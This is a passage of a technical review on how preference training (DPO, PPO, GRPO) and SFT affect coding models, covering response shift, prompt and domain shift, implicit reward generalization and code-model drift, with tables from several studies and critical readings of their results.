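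*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies models that adapt to individual users. It proves that the total loss from choosing the wrong response stays bounded exactly when users are diverse enough for their preferences to distinguish between similar candidate explanations of what people want. The theorem concerns differences in preferences rather than in prompts, but it gives a reason to expect that more data from a narrow group of users may leave some questions about what people want unanswered.

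Shared features can make up for missing prompts, as they can for missing responses. In Kim and colleagues' linear setting, what the model learns on one prompt applies to any other with the same features, even one that was not in the training data. They also describe a scheme that changes the training prompts. Half of the data comes from the usual prompts, answered by the current model, and half from prompts and responses chosen to be informative about every feature. They prove that, with large enough batches, two rounds of this training are enough to come close to the target policy on the usual prompts. For this to work on terse requests, a coding model would have to represent "fix the retry bug" and its fully specified equivalent in much the same way, and be able to find the information the terse version leaves out.

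## Training experiments on code

Theory suggests that DPO can go wrong when its preference pairs contain programs the model would rarely write itself. Several teams have tested this on code by changing either the model that preference training starts from or the source of the programs in the pairs, then running the trained model's programs against tests. Their results mainly concern response shift. Most of the models are small and the oldest date from 2023, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current coding models.

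### The starting model

In the 2024 paper that contains their theorem, Xu and colleagues also compared DPO and PPO on APPS, a benchmark of problems from programming websites at three levels of difficulty. They ran each method on CodeLlama-13B, an open coding model from Meta, once with the pretrained version as the reference model and once with an SFT version. The table gives the average pass@5.

| Reference model | DPO | PPO |
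|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CodeLlama-13B | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B after SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% |

PPO needed no reward model here because a program scored 10 points if it passed every test and zero otherwise. Because the SFT version is closer to the preference data, Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to the distance between the reference model and those data.

DPO's 12.8% is barely higher than the SFT model's score before any preference training, which was about 12.7%. That figure is an average of the scores the team reports for each difficulty level, weighted by the number of test problems at each level. PPO added about 2.4 points to the SFT score. In another set of runs with three values of $\beta$, DPO scored between 12.0% and 12.6%, slightly below SFT alone.

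The model scored 0.24% after DPO, while the pretrained model scored about 8.5% by the same weighting with a few worked examples in its prompt. The examples make the comparison imperfect, but DPO seems to have destroyed most of what the pretrained model could do.

SFT brings the model closer to the programs in the pairs, but it also teaches the model to answer a contest problem with a complete program, so the experiment does not show that distance from the data caused this result. DPO is poorly suited to teaching the model to write complete programs because its loss only compares programs, whereas PPO can learn from whichever of the model's own programs pass.

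More SFT may not always be better. The coding model in *CWM* (2025) had SFT on 100 billion tokens, and its developers wanted to keep it from overfitting to that data before RL began.

### A score of zero on CodeContests

Xu and colleagues' most striking result comes from the larger CodeLlama-34B on CodeContests, a harder benchmark. For each problem, they generated 1,000 programs, ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted ten to the hidden tests.

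| Method | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

For plain DPO, the team paired correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, none of which CodeLlama had generated. For iterative DPO, they used programs generated by the current model, labelled them by running the tests, and made the trained model the reference for the next round.

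Response shift could explain the score of zero. The trained model produced many meaningless snippets of code, as one would expect if probability had moved to text outside the pairs. Iterative DPO recovered a little but still ended 12 points below the SFT model, even though the test-based labels for its programs were almost perfectly accurate. Replacing the dataset's programs with the model's own was therefore not enough to fix the problem, whatever its cause.

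Iterative DPO came closer to matching PPO on a chat dataset about safety than it did on code. DPO on the existing safety pairs gave Llama-2-7B a safe-answer rate of 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised this to 99.9%, level with PPO, although the answers were less helpful than PPO's. One likely reason iterative DPO did better on safety is that a model can become safe by refusing, whereas one small error can make a program fail hidden tests.

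The settings for DPO may also be to blame, as the team tuned them less thoroughly than those for PPO. They used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a single pass through the data, and tried several batch sizes. They varied $\beta$ on APPS, where it made little difference, but not on CodeContests. Basic PPO, with a batch size of 64, also damaged the model on CodeContests, reducing pass@1,000 from 12.0% after SFT to 7.7%. Three changes raised that figure to 21.4%: larger batches, normalised advantages (rescaled estimates of how much better a response did than expected) and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. The team also trained PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems.

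A model that solved 15% of the problems before DPO and none afterwards probably collapsed during training, so the zero is weak evidence about how DPO usually performs on code. Response shift may well have contributed to the collapse, but these runs can't show how much. A better test would keep the settings fixed and change only the source of the programs in the preference pairs.

### Pairs from the model's own programs

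Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, came close to running that test. They collected problems and unit tests from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, and had each model write eight programs per problem. For each problem, they randomly picked one program that passed all the tests as the chosen response and one that failed as the rejected response, which gave about 3,000 pairs.

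DPO on these pairs improved all three instruction-tuned models tested. CodeQwen1.5-7B rose from 82.9% to 87.8% pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and from 78.3% to 80.4% on MBPP, a larger set of basic ones. The team then swapped the pairs between two models, so that each was trained on the other's programs. The next table gives pass@1 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems.

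| Model and benchmark | Before DPO | Own pairs | Other model's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-7B, HumanEval+ | 77.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B, MBPP+ | 66.7% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, HumanEval+ | 70.7% | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, MBPP+ | 65.1% | 67.7% | 64.0% |

Each model did better when trained on its own pairs than on the other's, and training on CodeQwen's pairs left DeepSeek-Coder worse than it started. This is the most direct evidence here that response shift matters for code, but it is modest. On HumanEval+, the difference between the two sets of pairs is five problems for CodeQwen and six for DeepSeek-Coder, and the team reports one result per condition. The swap may also have changed the prompts slightly. A problem yields a pair only if the model solves it at least once and fails at least once in eight attempts, so the two models' pairs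 probably cover somewhat different problems.

That selection rule may help explain why DPO worked for Miao and colleagues and not for Xu and colleagues. On APPS, Xu's team sampled five programs per problem. When none passed, as happened for many problems, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. The two programs in such a pair have different authors, so DPO can reduce its loss by learning to distinguish the authors instead of learning which program is correct. Miao's team left these problems out, so they had no pairs for the hardest ones. For Seed-Coder, ByteDance sampled hundreds of responses per prompt, which takes more compute but is a way to get both sides of a hard pair from the same model.

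HumanEval and MBPP are also much easier benchmarks than APPS and CodeContests. On APPS, iterative DPO scored below SFT at all three model sizes Xu and colleagues tested. PPO did not improve on SFT for the 7-billion-parameter model either, but it did better relative to SFT as model size increased. On APPS introductory problems, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 38.6% after SFT, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO.

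Miao and colleagues argue that DPO should suit code better than PPO, because a typical test-based reward scores a program with one syntax error the same as a program with many. In one of their examples, DPO's implied reward differs between two incorrect programs. They do not show that the program with the higher implied reward is closer to being correct, and they did not train any model with PPO. Their results are good evidence for using a model's own programs in DPO, but they leave open whether DPO or PPO is better.

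### Pretrained and instruction-tuned models

Preference training can also start from the pretrained model instead of the version its developer instruction-tuned before release. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, compared the two starting points for five models. In their pipeline, a model turns real functions into instructions, then answers each instruction several times. Passing answers become chosen responses, and failing ones become rejected responses. They made separate data for functional quality (correctness and efficiency) and non-functional quality (such as readability and style).

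Each model went through SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO or BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several responses and contrasts it with the worst. The table shows the effect of SFT plus DPO. On the CODAL benchmark, GPT-3.5 rates answers out of 10 for instruction following, explanation, efficiency, readability and style.

| Model | HumanEval, from pretrained | HumanEval, from instruction-tuned | CODAL, from pretrained | CODAL, from instruction-tuned |
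|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 37.2% → 53.0% | 61.0% → 56.1% | 0.03 → 0.03 | 5.42 → 6.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.0% → 73.8% | 85.4% → 85.4% | 1.27 → 1.42 | 7.59 → 7.58 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 3.0% → 1.8% | 39.0% → 37.2% | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 33.5% → 34.1% | 66.5% → 66.5% | 0.19 → 0.18 | 3.35 → 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 46.3% → 43.9% | 72.0% → 73.2% | 1.15 → 1.36 | 6.19 → 6.20 |

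Sivapiran and Uddin report that pretrained models gain more in relative terms but generally remain behind the instruction-tuned ones. The relative changes are often misleading. The largest functional decline, 40% for pretrained CodeLlama, is a drop from about five of 164 problems solved to three. The largest non-functional gain, 75% for the same model with BoNBoN, is a rise from 0.48 to 0.84 on a ten-point scale.

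The researchers also conclude that non-functional quality improves more consistently than correctness. Among the instruction-tuned models, however, DPO clearly raised the average CODAL score of only one, Llama-3-8B. It lowered CodeLlama's score and left the other three almost unchanged. The ratings are also uncertain, since GPT-3.5 agreed only moderately with a human annotator when ratings one point apart counted as agreement.

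The advantage of instruction-tuned models does not hold in every case and seems to depend on the coding problems. On MBPP, pretrained Llama-3-8B reached 69.0% after SFT and DPO, while the instruction-tuned version scored 64.6% before further training and 63.0% after it. The corresponding scores for CodeLlama were 60.8%, 54.8% and 53.7%.

Sivapiran and Uddin put every model through SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, so their good results from pretrained models don't conflict with the 0.24% that Xu and colleagues got from a pretrained reference. For Llama-3-8B, SFT alone raised HumanEval from 37.2% to 47.0%, more than half of the total gain. Their comparison is therefore between models with one round of SFT and models with two.

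Response shift may also have affected the comparison. Sivapiran and Uddin describe their pairs as self-generated, but they list one functional and one non-functional dataset per model family rather than per version. If both versions of Llama-3-8B used the same pairs, at least one of them learned from programs it had not written. That might partly explain why SFT lowered the instruction-tuned version's HumanEval score from 61.0% to 57.9% before DPO.

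### SFT, DPO or both

In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025), people and models with 32 to 34 billion parameters wrote the programs in the preference pairs, while the trained models had 1 to 7 billion, so every trained model faced response shift. Prompt shift was largely absent because the team split the APPS test set at random, keeping 500 problems for testing and drawing the training pairs from the other 4,500. Most of the data are therefore nearly the opposite of a deployment setting, where the prompts change.

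Yin and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing between SFT and DPO. When a checker can confirm that a solution is as good as possible, as with correctness, they expected SFT to be enough. When a better solution might always exist, as with efficiency, they expected SFT followed by DPO to do best, because DPO could help the model find better solutions than those in the examples. They trained six models on six preferences using SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO.

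DPO alone never gave the best result on the main measure for any preference. For the smallest DeepSeek-Coder, it reduced the share of problems solved within five attempts from 8.6% to 8.0%. SFT raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's share of secure programs from 70.2% to 86.8%, while DPO raised it to only 71.9%.

The choice between SFT and the sequence is less clear. The next table shows, for each, how many of the 500 test problems had at least one program out of five that passed the tests and met the preference. The last column gives the lowest and highest differences across the six models.

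| Preference | Models on which the sequence beat SFT | Difference from SFT, in problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 of 6 | −12 to 0 |
| No code smells (signs of poor structure) | 0 of 6 | −5 to −3 |
| Efficiency | 4 of 6 | −13 to +2 |
| Low complexity | 1 of 6 | −12 to +4 |
| Conciseness | 4 of 6 | −1 to +6 |

The results for correctness and code smells support the rule. The efficiency results barely support it, since the sequence was never ahead by more than two problems. Low complexity is a counterexample on this measure, as SFT did better for five models. The team tested security on a separate benchmark, where the two approaches were within a percentage point of each other.

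DPO after SFT looks better if one counts only passing programs, since conciseness among these improved for all six models. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the share of passing programs that met the standard rose from 86.8% to 97.2%. However, the sequence sometimes reduced the number of programs that passed, and a developer who needs working code would probably not accept that in exchange for conciseness.

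Yin and colleagues also tracked how the probability of programs changed during training. SFT made the chosen programs more likely. DPO made both chosen and rejected programs less likely, even after SFT, so likelihood displacement occurs in coding models as well as in chat models. The team suggests that the lost probability could go to programs more efficient than any in the data. This is possible, but training on a fixed set of pairs gives the model no feedback on whether the programs it now favors are more efficient. The small efficiency gains suggest that the shift to more efficient programs happened rarely.

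The proposed remedy is a loss that mixes SFT and DPO, relying on SFT while the model assigns the responses low probability and shifting towards DPO as that probability rises. It beat applying the two in sequence in many of the efficiency, complexity and conciseness comparisons. On correctness, it matched SFT for two models and did worse for four.

The origin of the chosen programs may explain why these results differ from those of Miao and colleagues, who found DPO better than fine-tuning on the chosen programs alone. In Miao's experiments, that kind of fine-tuning lowered nine of twelve scores, left two unchanged and raised one. The model itself had written the chosen programs, so imitating them taught it little. In Yin's experiments, they came from people and larger models, so imitating them could teach the smaller model skills it lacked. DPO benefits from pairs the model could have written,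 while SFT has most to offer when the examples are better than the model's own work.

### What SFT and reinforcement learning change

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured token by token how far training moves a model's habits of expression, which test scores do not show. They turned contest problems into everyday stories with numerical or text answers, and used accepted programs to compute the answers and intermediate steps. They then trained models on these with SFT or with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that samples several responses to each prompt and scores them relative to one another.

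To compare the two, they had each trained model answer reasoning and maths questions, always choosing its most likely token. At every position, they checked how the original model ranked that token.

| Rank of the token in the original model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78.9% | 95.1% |
| Second or third | 15.6% | 4.8% |
| Fourth or lower | 5.5% | 0.2% |

About 55 of every 1,000 tokens from the SFT model were outside the original model's top three, compared with about two from the RL model. After SFT, these tokens often came from words such as "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid". After RL, they more often came from words about calculation, such as "count" and "sum". Zhang and colleagues interpret the SFT words as the surface style of the training corpus, and argue that SFT taught the model this style as well as how to solve the problems.

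*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the token probabilities of the original and trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B at each position on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. As in the first comparison, RL changed the model less than SFT did. It changed probabilities at a smaller fraction of positions, where it mostly reordered tokens that already had high probability in the original model.

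The finding that SFT changes more tokens is therefore fairly solid for maths, but neither comparison measured it on code. Its cause is uncertain. In Zhang's experiments, SFT used responses from other sources, while RL used the model's own. SFT also used about 114,000 examples, compared with roughly 10,000 prompts for RL, and a learning rate five times as high. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training. Some may also come from response shift, and that part would shrink if SFT used the model's own responses.

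The words "algorithm" and "grid" could reflect style, but they could equally reflect the subject of a problem, so they are weak evidence that SFT teaches surface style. If it does, a coding model might depend on wording that developers don't use, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this on developers' requests. They found that RL helped more than SFT on three coding benchmarks. The average score of Qwen3-8B rose from 44.6% to 44.8% with SFT and to 48.0% with RL.

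### Experiments that change the prompts

All these designs vary the responses or the starting model, but seldom the prompts. Xu's and Yin's teams trained and tested on problems from the same benchmarks. Sivapiran and Uddin had models write their own instructions, so the prompts differed between model families, but their design doesn't isolate the effect of that difference.

An exception is an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained models on contest problems in roughly their original wording and on story versions of the same problems. They then averaged the models' scores on HumanEval, MBPP and CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can work out what input a function received.

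| Model | Before training | SFT, original wording | SFT, stories | RL, original wording | RL, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 44.8% | 46.2% | 42.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.6% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 28.3% | 25.8% | 29.2% | 27.3% | 32.3% |

RL on the stories gave better results than RL on the original problems for all three models, by 1.4 to 7.2 points. Zhang and colleagues believe that the original wording encourages a model to recall a familiar program instead of reasoning. In a preliminary test that asked only for the answer, a Qwen3 model tried to write code for 38.7% of the original problems and 0.7% of the stories.

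With SFT, training on the stories gave better results on average for two of the three models, but training on the original wording gave better results on HumanEval for all three. Wording may not be the only difference between the two sets of training data, because the team mixed the stories with maths solutions by default and may not have done so with the original problems.

The wording of training prompts can change coding scores by several points, about as much as the source of the responses did in Miao's swap. But neither version of the problems asks for a program or resembles a developer's message about a failing build. The experiment changes the training prompts and keeps the benchmark prompts fixed, so it cannot show how well either version would prepare a model for real requests.

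## Experiments that change the users, the period or the domain

The prompts a model receives also change when new people start using it, regular users find new uses for it, or companies apply it to fields that its training data barely cover. Several teams have imitated these changes by training models on one population of prompts and testing them on another. Most of this work concerns chat and summaries, and the main study on code uses older models that each perform a single task.

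### A chat log split by time, user and place

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) describes LENS, an experiment based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that ByteDance also used for Seed-Coder. WildChat's creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share the conversations. Seegmiller and Preum kept about 479,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, used only the first message and first response of each, and split the prompts in three ways.

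| Split | Populations | Prompts per training set | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 equal blocks in date order, called "months" | 10,000 | 64 |
| User group | 8 groups, by when users first appeared and how many prompts a day they sent | 10,000 | 56 |
| Place | 9 cities, states or regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo | 5,000 | 72 |

Each of the 192 settings combines a training population with a different test population. The team produced 81 models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B on each of 27 training sets. They used SFT on responses from OpenAI's models, with no preference training. The 27 sets contain about 225,000 prompts. The study's total of 4.68 million training prompts is higher because it counts a set again for every setting and base model that uses it.

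For each setting, the team also trained an "oracle", which is the same base model fine-tuned on the same amount of data from the test population. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 100 test prompts and picked the better answer or declared a tie. The table gives the averages over the three base models. (The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%.)

| Split | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
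|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Place | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

The study's headline figure of 73% is the share of comparisons that models lost to their oracles, averaged over all settings. It does not measure how much worse their answers were, although Seegmiller and Preum present it as a large drop in performance. If a judge always gave the oracle's answers 8.1 out of 10 and the other model's answers 8.0, the model would lose every comparison with answers about 1% worse. A model exactly as good as its oracle would still lose about 42% of comparisons if 16% were ties.

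Across time periods, the models lost about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, a small disadvantage that tended to grow with the gap between the training and test periods. Across user groups and places, they lost 98% or 99% of such comparisons.

### Why the models almost never won

A win rate of 1% is surprisingly low for two copies of a model that differ only in a few thousand training examples. Greater differences between the prompts do not explain it. Seegmiller and Preum measured similarity with MAUVE, which scores the overlap between two sets of texts and is close to 1 when they match. The average was 0.54 for the time splits and 0.61 for the user groups, so the user groups were slightly more alike than the periods, yet their loss rate was about twice as high. Prompts from Tokyo and California also had a MAUVE score of 0.54, and models trained on the Tokyo prompts and tested on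 the California prompts lost 77% of comparisons.

Better training data in some groups can't explain the oracles' advantage either, because the team tested every pair of groups in both directions. If California's conversations were simply better training data, California's model would also have beaten the oracles in other places. The models hardly ever won outside their own population, so the advantage must be specific to the prompts of the oracle's own group or place, or come from how the team ran the comparisons.

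Part of the contrast with the time splits comes from how the oracles' training data was chosen. The oracle for month 7 trained on a random sample from months 0 to 7, so only about one example in eight came from month 7. Half came from months 0 to 3, the same period used to train one of the models it was compared with. In the other two splits, the oracle trained only on data from the test population, and the model it was compared with had no data from that population.

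Repeated prompts probably contributed too. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but describe no step to remove near-duplicates or to keep each user's prompts on one side of the split. An oracle could therefore be trained on a user's template and tested on the same template with a different word filled in. Naous, Laban and colleagues took both precautions when they used WildChat in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), and removing near-duplicates alone cut the number of English conversations from 478,498 to 384,336. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found 4,335 conversations that used variations of a single viral template for writing image prompts, in a sample of about 27,000 from a later and larger release of WildChat.

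A few people also wrote a large share of the prompts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that 2% of the users who requested fiction in WildChat accounted for more than 80% of those conversations. Keeping one conversation per user cut fiction's share of the sample from 34% to 7.1%. The two example prompts from Pennsylvania that Seegmiller and Preum print are both requests for a script about college sports. The oracle for Pennsylvania may have learned the habits of a few prolific users rather than anything typical of the state. That would help those users in deployment, but not a new user from the same state.

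Near-duplicates are unlikely to explain the whole result. If a fifth of the test prompts had near-copies in the oracle's data and the oracle won all of those comparisons, while the others came out as they did in the time splits, the models would lose about 55% of comparisons and win 30%. For them to lose 88% and win 1%, near-duplicates would have to be far more common within each group or place than in WildChat as a whole.

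Seegmiller and Preum do not mention swapping the order of the two answers, so the judging could have been biased toward one position. That bias might account for some of the small difference over time, but it can't explain why the other splits were so much more lopsided, unless the order differed between splits. Those comparisons could also contain a mistake. Outsiders could not check in May 2026, because their *pkseeg/lens* repository still had a placeholder where the code should have been.

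The groups are uncertain because Seegmiller and Preum identified users by hashed IP addresses, so a heavy user whose address keeps changing looks like several light users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats user-level results from WildChat with caution for this reason. The language filter also let through some prompts in other languages, including an example prompt from Paris in French.

The 44% loss rate over time is therefore easier to interpret than the much higher rates across groups and places. LENS still does not isolate prompt shift, because each training prompt was paired with a response to imitate, and those responses may have changed too. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 contrasting pairs of prompts and found that the later ones tended to be longer and to include more instructions about format. A coding model could face a similar change as developers learn what to ask for, but LENS used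 general requests as test prompts and did not require any program to pass a test.

### Preference training in one domain, testing in another

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, starting from the pretrained versions, on preferences from a source domain and tested them on a target domain. They used DPO, PPO and GRPO, as well as KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model.

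Their hardest change of domain was from summarising informal Reddit posts to summarising news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one, in random order, and the win rate is the share of summaries it judged better than the human version. The next table shows Llama's win rates on news. Before any of this training, its win rate was 16.0%.

| Objective | Source data only | SFT on both domains | SFT on target domain | Pseudo-labels |
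|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 36.1% | 57.3% | 54.9% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 38.3% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 51.1% | 55.4% | 56.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 35.3% | 57.0% | 57.1% | 82.4% |
| PPO | 59.7% | 58.1% | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 60.7% | 63.1% | 80.2% |

The preference data in the middle two columns still came only from Reddit. With source data alone, DPO's win rate was 85.2% on Reddit posts and 38.3% on news. Adding news articles to the SFT stage raised the news win rate by 30 points without any new preference labels. The equivalent for a coding model would be to include examples of developers' requests in the SFT data while leaving the preference data unchanged.

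PPO and GRPO lost less performance than DPO when they had no target data, which fits the theoretical case for training on the model's own responses, but OLMo did not show this advantage. Its win rates on news after source-only training were 40.1% with DPO, 41.7% with PPO and 42.8% with GRPO, compared with 39.1% before training. DPO had not improved OLMo on Reddit posts either, so the small difference between OLMo's scores on the two domains is not evidence of robustness.

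The order of SFT stages mattered too. Llama scored 56.4% on news after SFT on news and then Reddit, but 35.2% after SFT on Reddit and then news. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that late training on news damaged the summarising skill learned from Reddit. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 54.9% Llama scored after SFT on news alone. Adding SFT on Reddit between SFT on news and DPO raised the win rate on news from 56.8% to 65.6%, which may be a more useful finding.

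### What pseudo-labels add

The pseudo-labels in the last column required no human preferences. For each news article, the larger Llama-3.3-70B wrote a summary, and the team labelled it as better than the human summary already in the dataset. Nobody compared the two summaries; the team assumed that the larger model's was better. They used these pairs for both SFT and preference training.

SFT on the larger model's summaries gave 83.4%, and adding DPO lowered this to 78.5%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger model on the target prompts rather than from learning preferences. The test also favours this method because it measures whether a summary beats the human one, and the pseudo-labels treat human summaries as the rejected responses. SFT on 10% of the pseudo-labels worked just as well, reaching 83.7%.

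The drawback was less varied summaries. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same article and measured semantic diversity as one minus their average similarity. Diversity fell from 0.46 after SFT on Reddit to 0.07 after SFT on pseudo-labels. GRPO with pseudo-labels kept more of it, at 0.25. Low diversity may be harmless in summaries, but a coding model that writes nearly the same program 16 times gains little from extra attempts. Its pass@1 could rise while its pass@16 falls. This effect is only a possibility, because Karouzos and colleagues did not test code.

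Moving from an engineering forum to a cooking forum hurt performance much less. Llama trained with DPO on source data alone had a win rate of 64.0% on engineering questions and 62.0% on cooking questions. The untrained model had already scored 61.4% on cooking, so there was little improvement to lose. Pseudo-labels raised the cooking win rate to 75.5%. The judge may also have missed some of the mismatch, because it often rated engineering-style explanations of cooking as helpful.

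The third test moved from cybercrime to violence and physical harm, and an automatic moderation tool checked the answers. For Llama with KTO, 35.5% of answers in the new domain passed after training on cybercrime alone. The share was 64.1% with SFT on both domains and 95.5% with pseudo-labels. Again, the adaptation data made a large difference while the preference objective stayed the same.

### DPO's implicit reward on new prompts

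A preference-trained model can also fail on new prompts because the reward it learned does not generalize to them. Developers can judge responses with the reward that a DPO policy implies. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared this implicit reward with a separately trained reward model. The paper measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response received the higher score, so random guessing would give 50%.

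The team trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three preference datasets, then tested each resulting model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The averages below weight the nine combinations of model and training data equally.

| Reward | Same dataset | Other datasets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit in the DPO policy | 76.7% | 63.5% | −13.2 points |
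| Separate reward model | 76.6% | 66.3% | −10.4 points |

The change of data reduced the accuracy of both kinds of reward by far more than the difference between them. Still, the separate reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in more than 90% of comparisons on unfamiliar data, up from about half on familiar data. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

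These datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so the team also tried to separate the two shifts in tests with Gemma-2B. To test prompt shift, they trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, rated by the same group of people. To test response shift, they kept the prompts and replaced the responses with ones from Llama-3-8B models. The implicit reward did worse than the separate model in both tests. The prompt-shift test also changes the responses to some extent, since new articles need new summaries.

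The implicit reward's deficit also affected later training. Lin and colleagues used the separate and implicit rewards to label Gemma-2B's responses to new prompts, then trained the model on each set of labels with iterative DPO. Before the first round, a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's in 10.1% of cases. After two rounds, that rate was 13.9% with the separate reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

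Shi, Song and colleagues' theoretical argument that rewards can be simpler to learn than policies may help explain this result. The result does not hold for every training dataset. After training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about a percentage point more accurate than the separate model on two of the five unfamiliar datasets. It was also more accurate on a set of reasoning questions (73.6% versus 62.0%), but less accurate on the same questions after training on either of the other two datasets.

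Lin and colleagues left experiments on code for future work. Their result matters most for coding models when a learned score replaces tests, as in *CodeScaler*. If a developer runs tests on each new program instead, the labels depend on the quality of the tests and not on how well a learned score generalises.

### Code models under five kinds of shift

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of shifts in code itself in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*. They fine-tuned five models from 2019 to 2021 (RoBERTa, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART) on one task at a time, then tested them on ordinary and shifted examples. None of the models had preference training, and the input was usually a program rather than a developer's request.

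Three of the five shifts change who wrote the code, when they wrote it, or its programming language. The other two are the token shift, which changes the words in a program, such as variable names, and the syntax shift, which changes its structure. For several tasks, the team created these two shifts automatically, using edits meant to preserve what the program does. The table shows the largest and smallest effects across the tested models, and some in between.

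| Shift | Task and measure | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Translating between Java and C#, exact match | −67.7 to −64.3 |
| Token | Finding Python code from a description, mean reciprocal rank | −41.4 to −30.4 |
| Token | Finding Java code from a description, mean reciprocal rank | −19.6 to −11.9 |
| Syntax | Classifying Python programs, 75-class dataset, accuracy | −15.7 to −12.6 |
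| Syntax | Classifying Python programs, 800-class dataset, accuracy | +1.2 to +2.1 |
| Time | Writing code for changed library functions, pass@1 | −5.9 and +2.4 |
| Time | Classifying Python programs, accuracy | +1.1 to +1.6 |
| User | Classifying Java and Python programs, accuracy | −0.4 to +1.2 |

The language shift reduced exact matches to zero. The dataset contains only Java and C#, so the models were apparently trained to translate in one direction and tested in the other, which is closer to a new task than to a change of style within a familiar one.

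Mean reciprocal rank, the measure used for code search, is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct program in the results. Changing names in the programs cut it by at least 30 points for Python, while changing their structure cut it by at most 1.2. The models apparently relied on words shared by the description and the code, so a developer's choice of names could affect a search even when the program does the same thing. In program repair, structural changes did more harm than token changes, reducing exact matches by 7 to 11 points compared with 2 to 6.

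Changing the programmer had almost no effect in this study, whereas in LENS the model lost almost every comparison with an oracle after the user group changed. The results are compatible. Shi, Chen and colleagues varied who wrote a program but kept the classification task the same, while the users in LENS differed in what they asked for. The LENS comparison also counted even small differences from the oracle as losses. A coding assistant may cope well with an unfamiliar programmer's style and still struggle when that programmer asks for an unfamiliar kind of work.

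The results over time also depend on what changed. Python programs from a different period were slightly easier to classify, but changes to library functions reduced CodeT5's pass@1 by 5.9 points, or about eight of the 134 test problems. PLBART solved about three more problems. The test is too small to show whether library changes generally cause failures, but it comes closer than classification does to cases where the correct answer has changed.

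### Adapting the code models

Shi, Chen and colleagues then continued training the models on 80% of the shifted examples, with correct answers, and kept the other 20% for testing. For Python search, CodeT5's mean reciprocal rank on the renamed programs rose from 34.0% to about 71.6%. Some of this gain may come from the smaller test set, because the first score used the full shifted test set and the second used only the held-out 20%, and finding the right program is easier with fewer candidates.

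The model also improved on the original test set, from 64.4% to about 81.3%. The team had made the renamed programs from that test set, so the extra training exposed the model to most of the answers with different names. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that learning the shifted examples also helps on familiar ones.

In translation, gains on the shifted examples came with losses on the original task. Ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted examples raised CodeT5's exact matches on them from 0% to 41.0%, but its score on the original Java-to-C# task fell from 64.3% to zero. Replay, which mixes original examples into the new training, gave 34.5% on the shifted task and kept 35.2% on the original. For structural changes in Java classification, the best method raised CodeBERT's accuracy only from 81.5% to 82.4%. The size of the loss a shift caused therefore did not show how difficult the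 shift was to correct.

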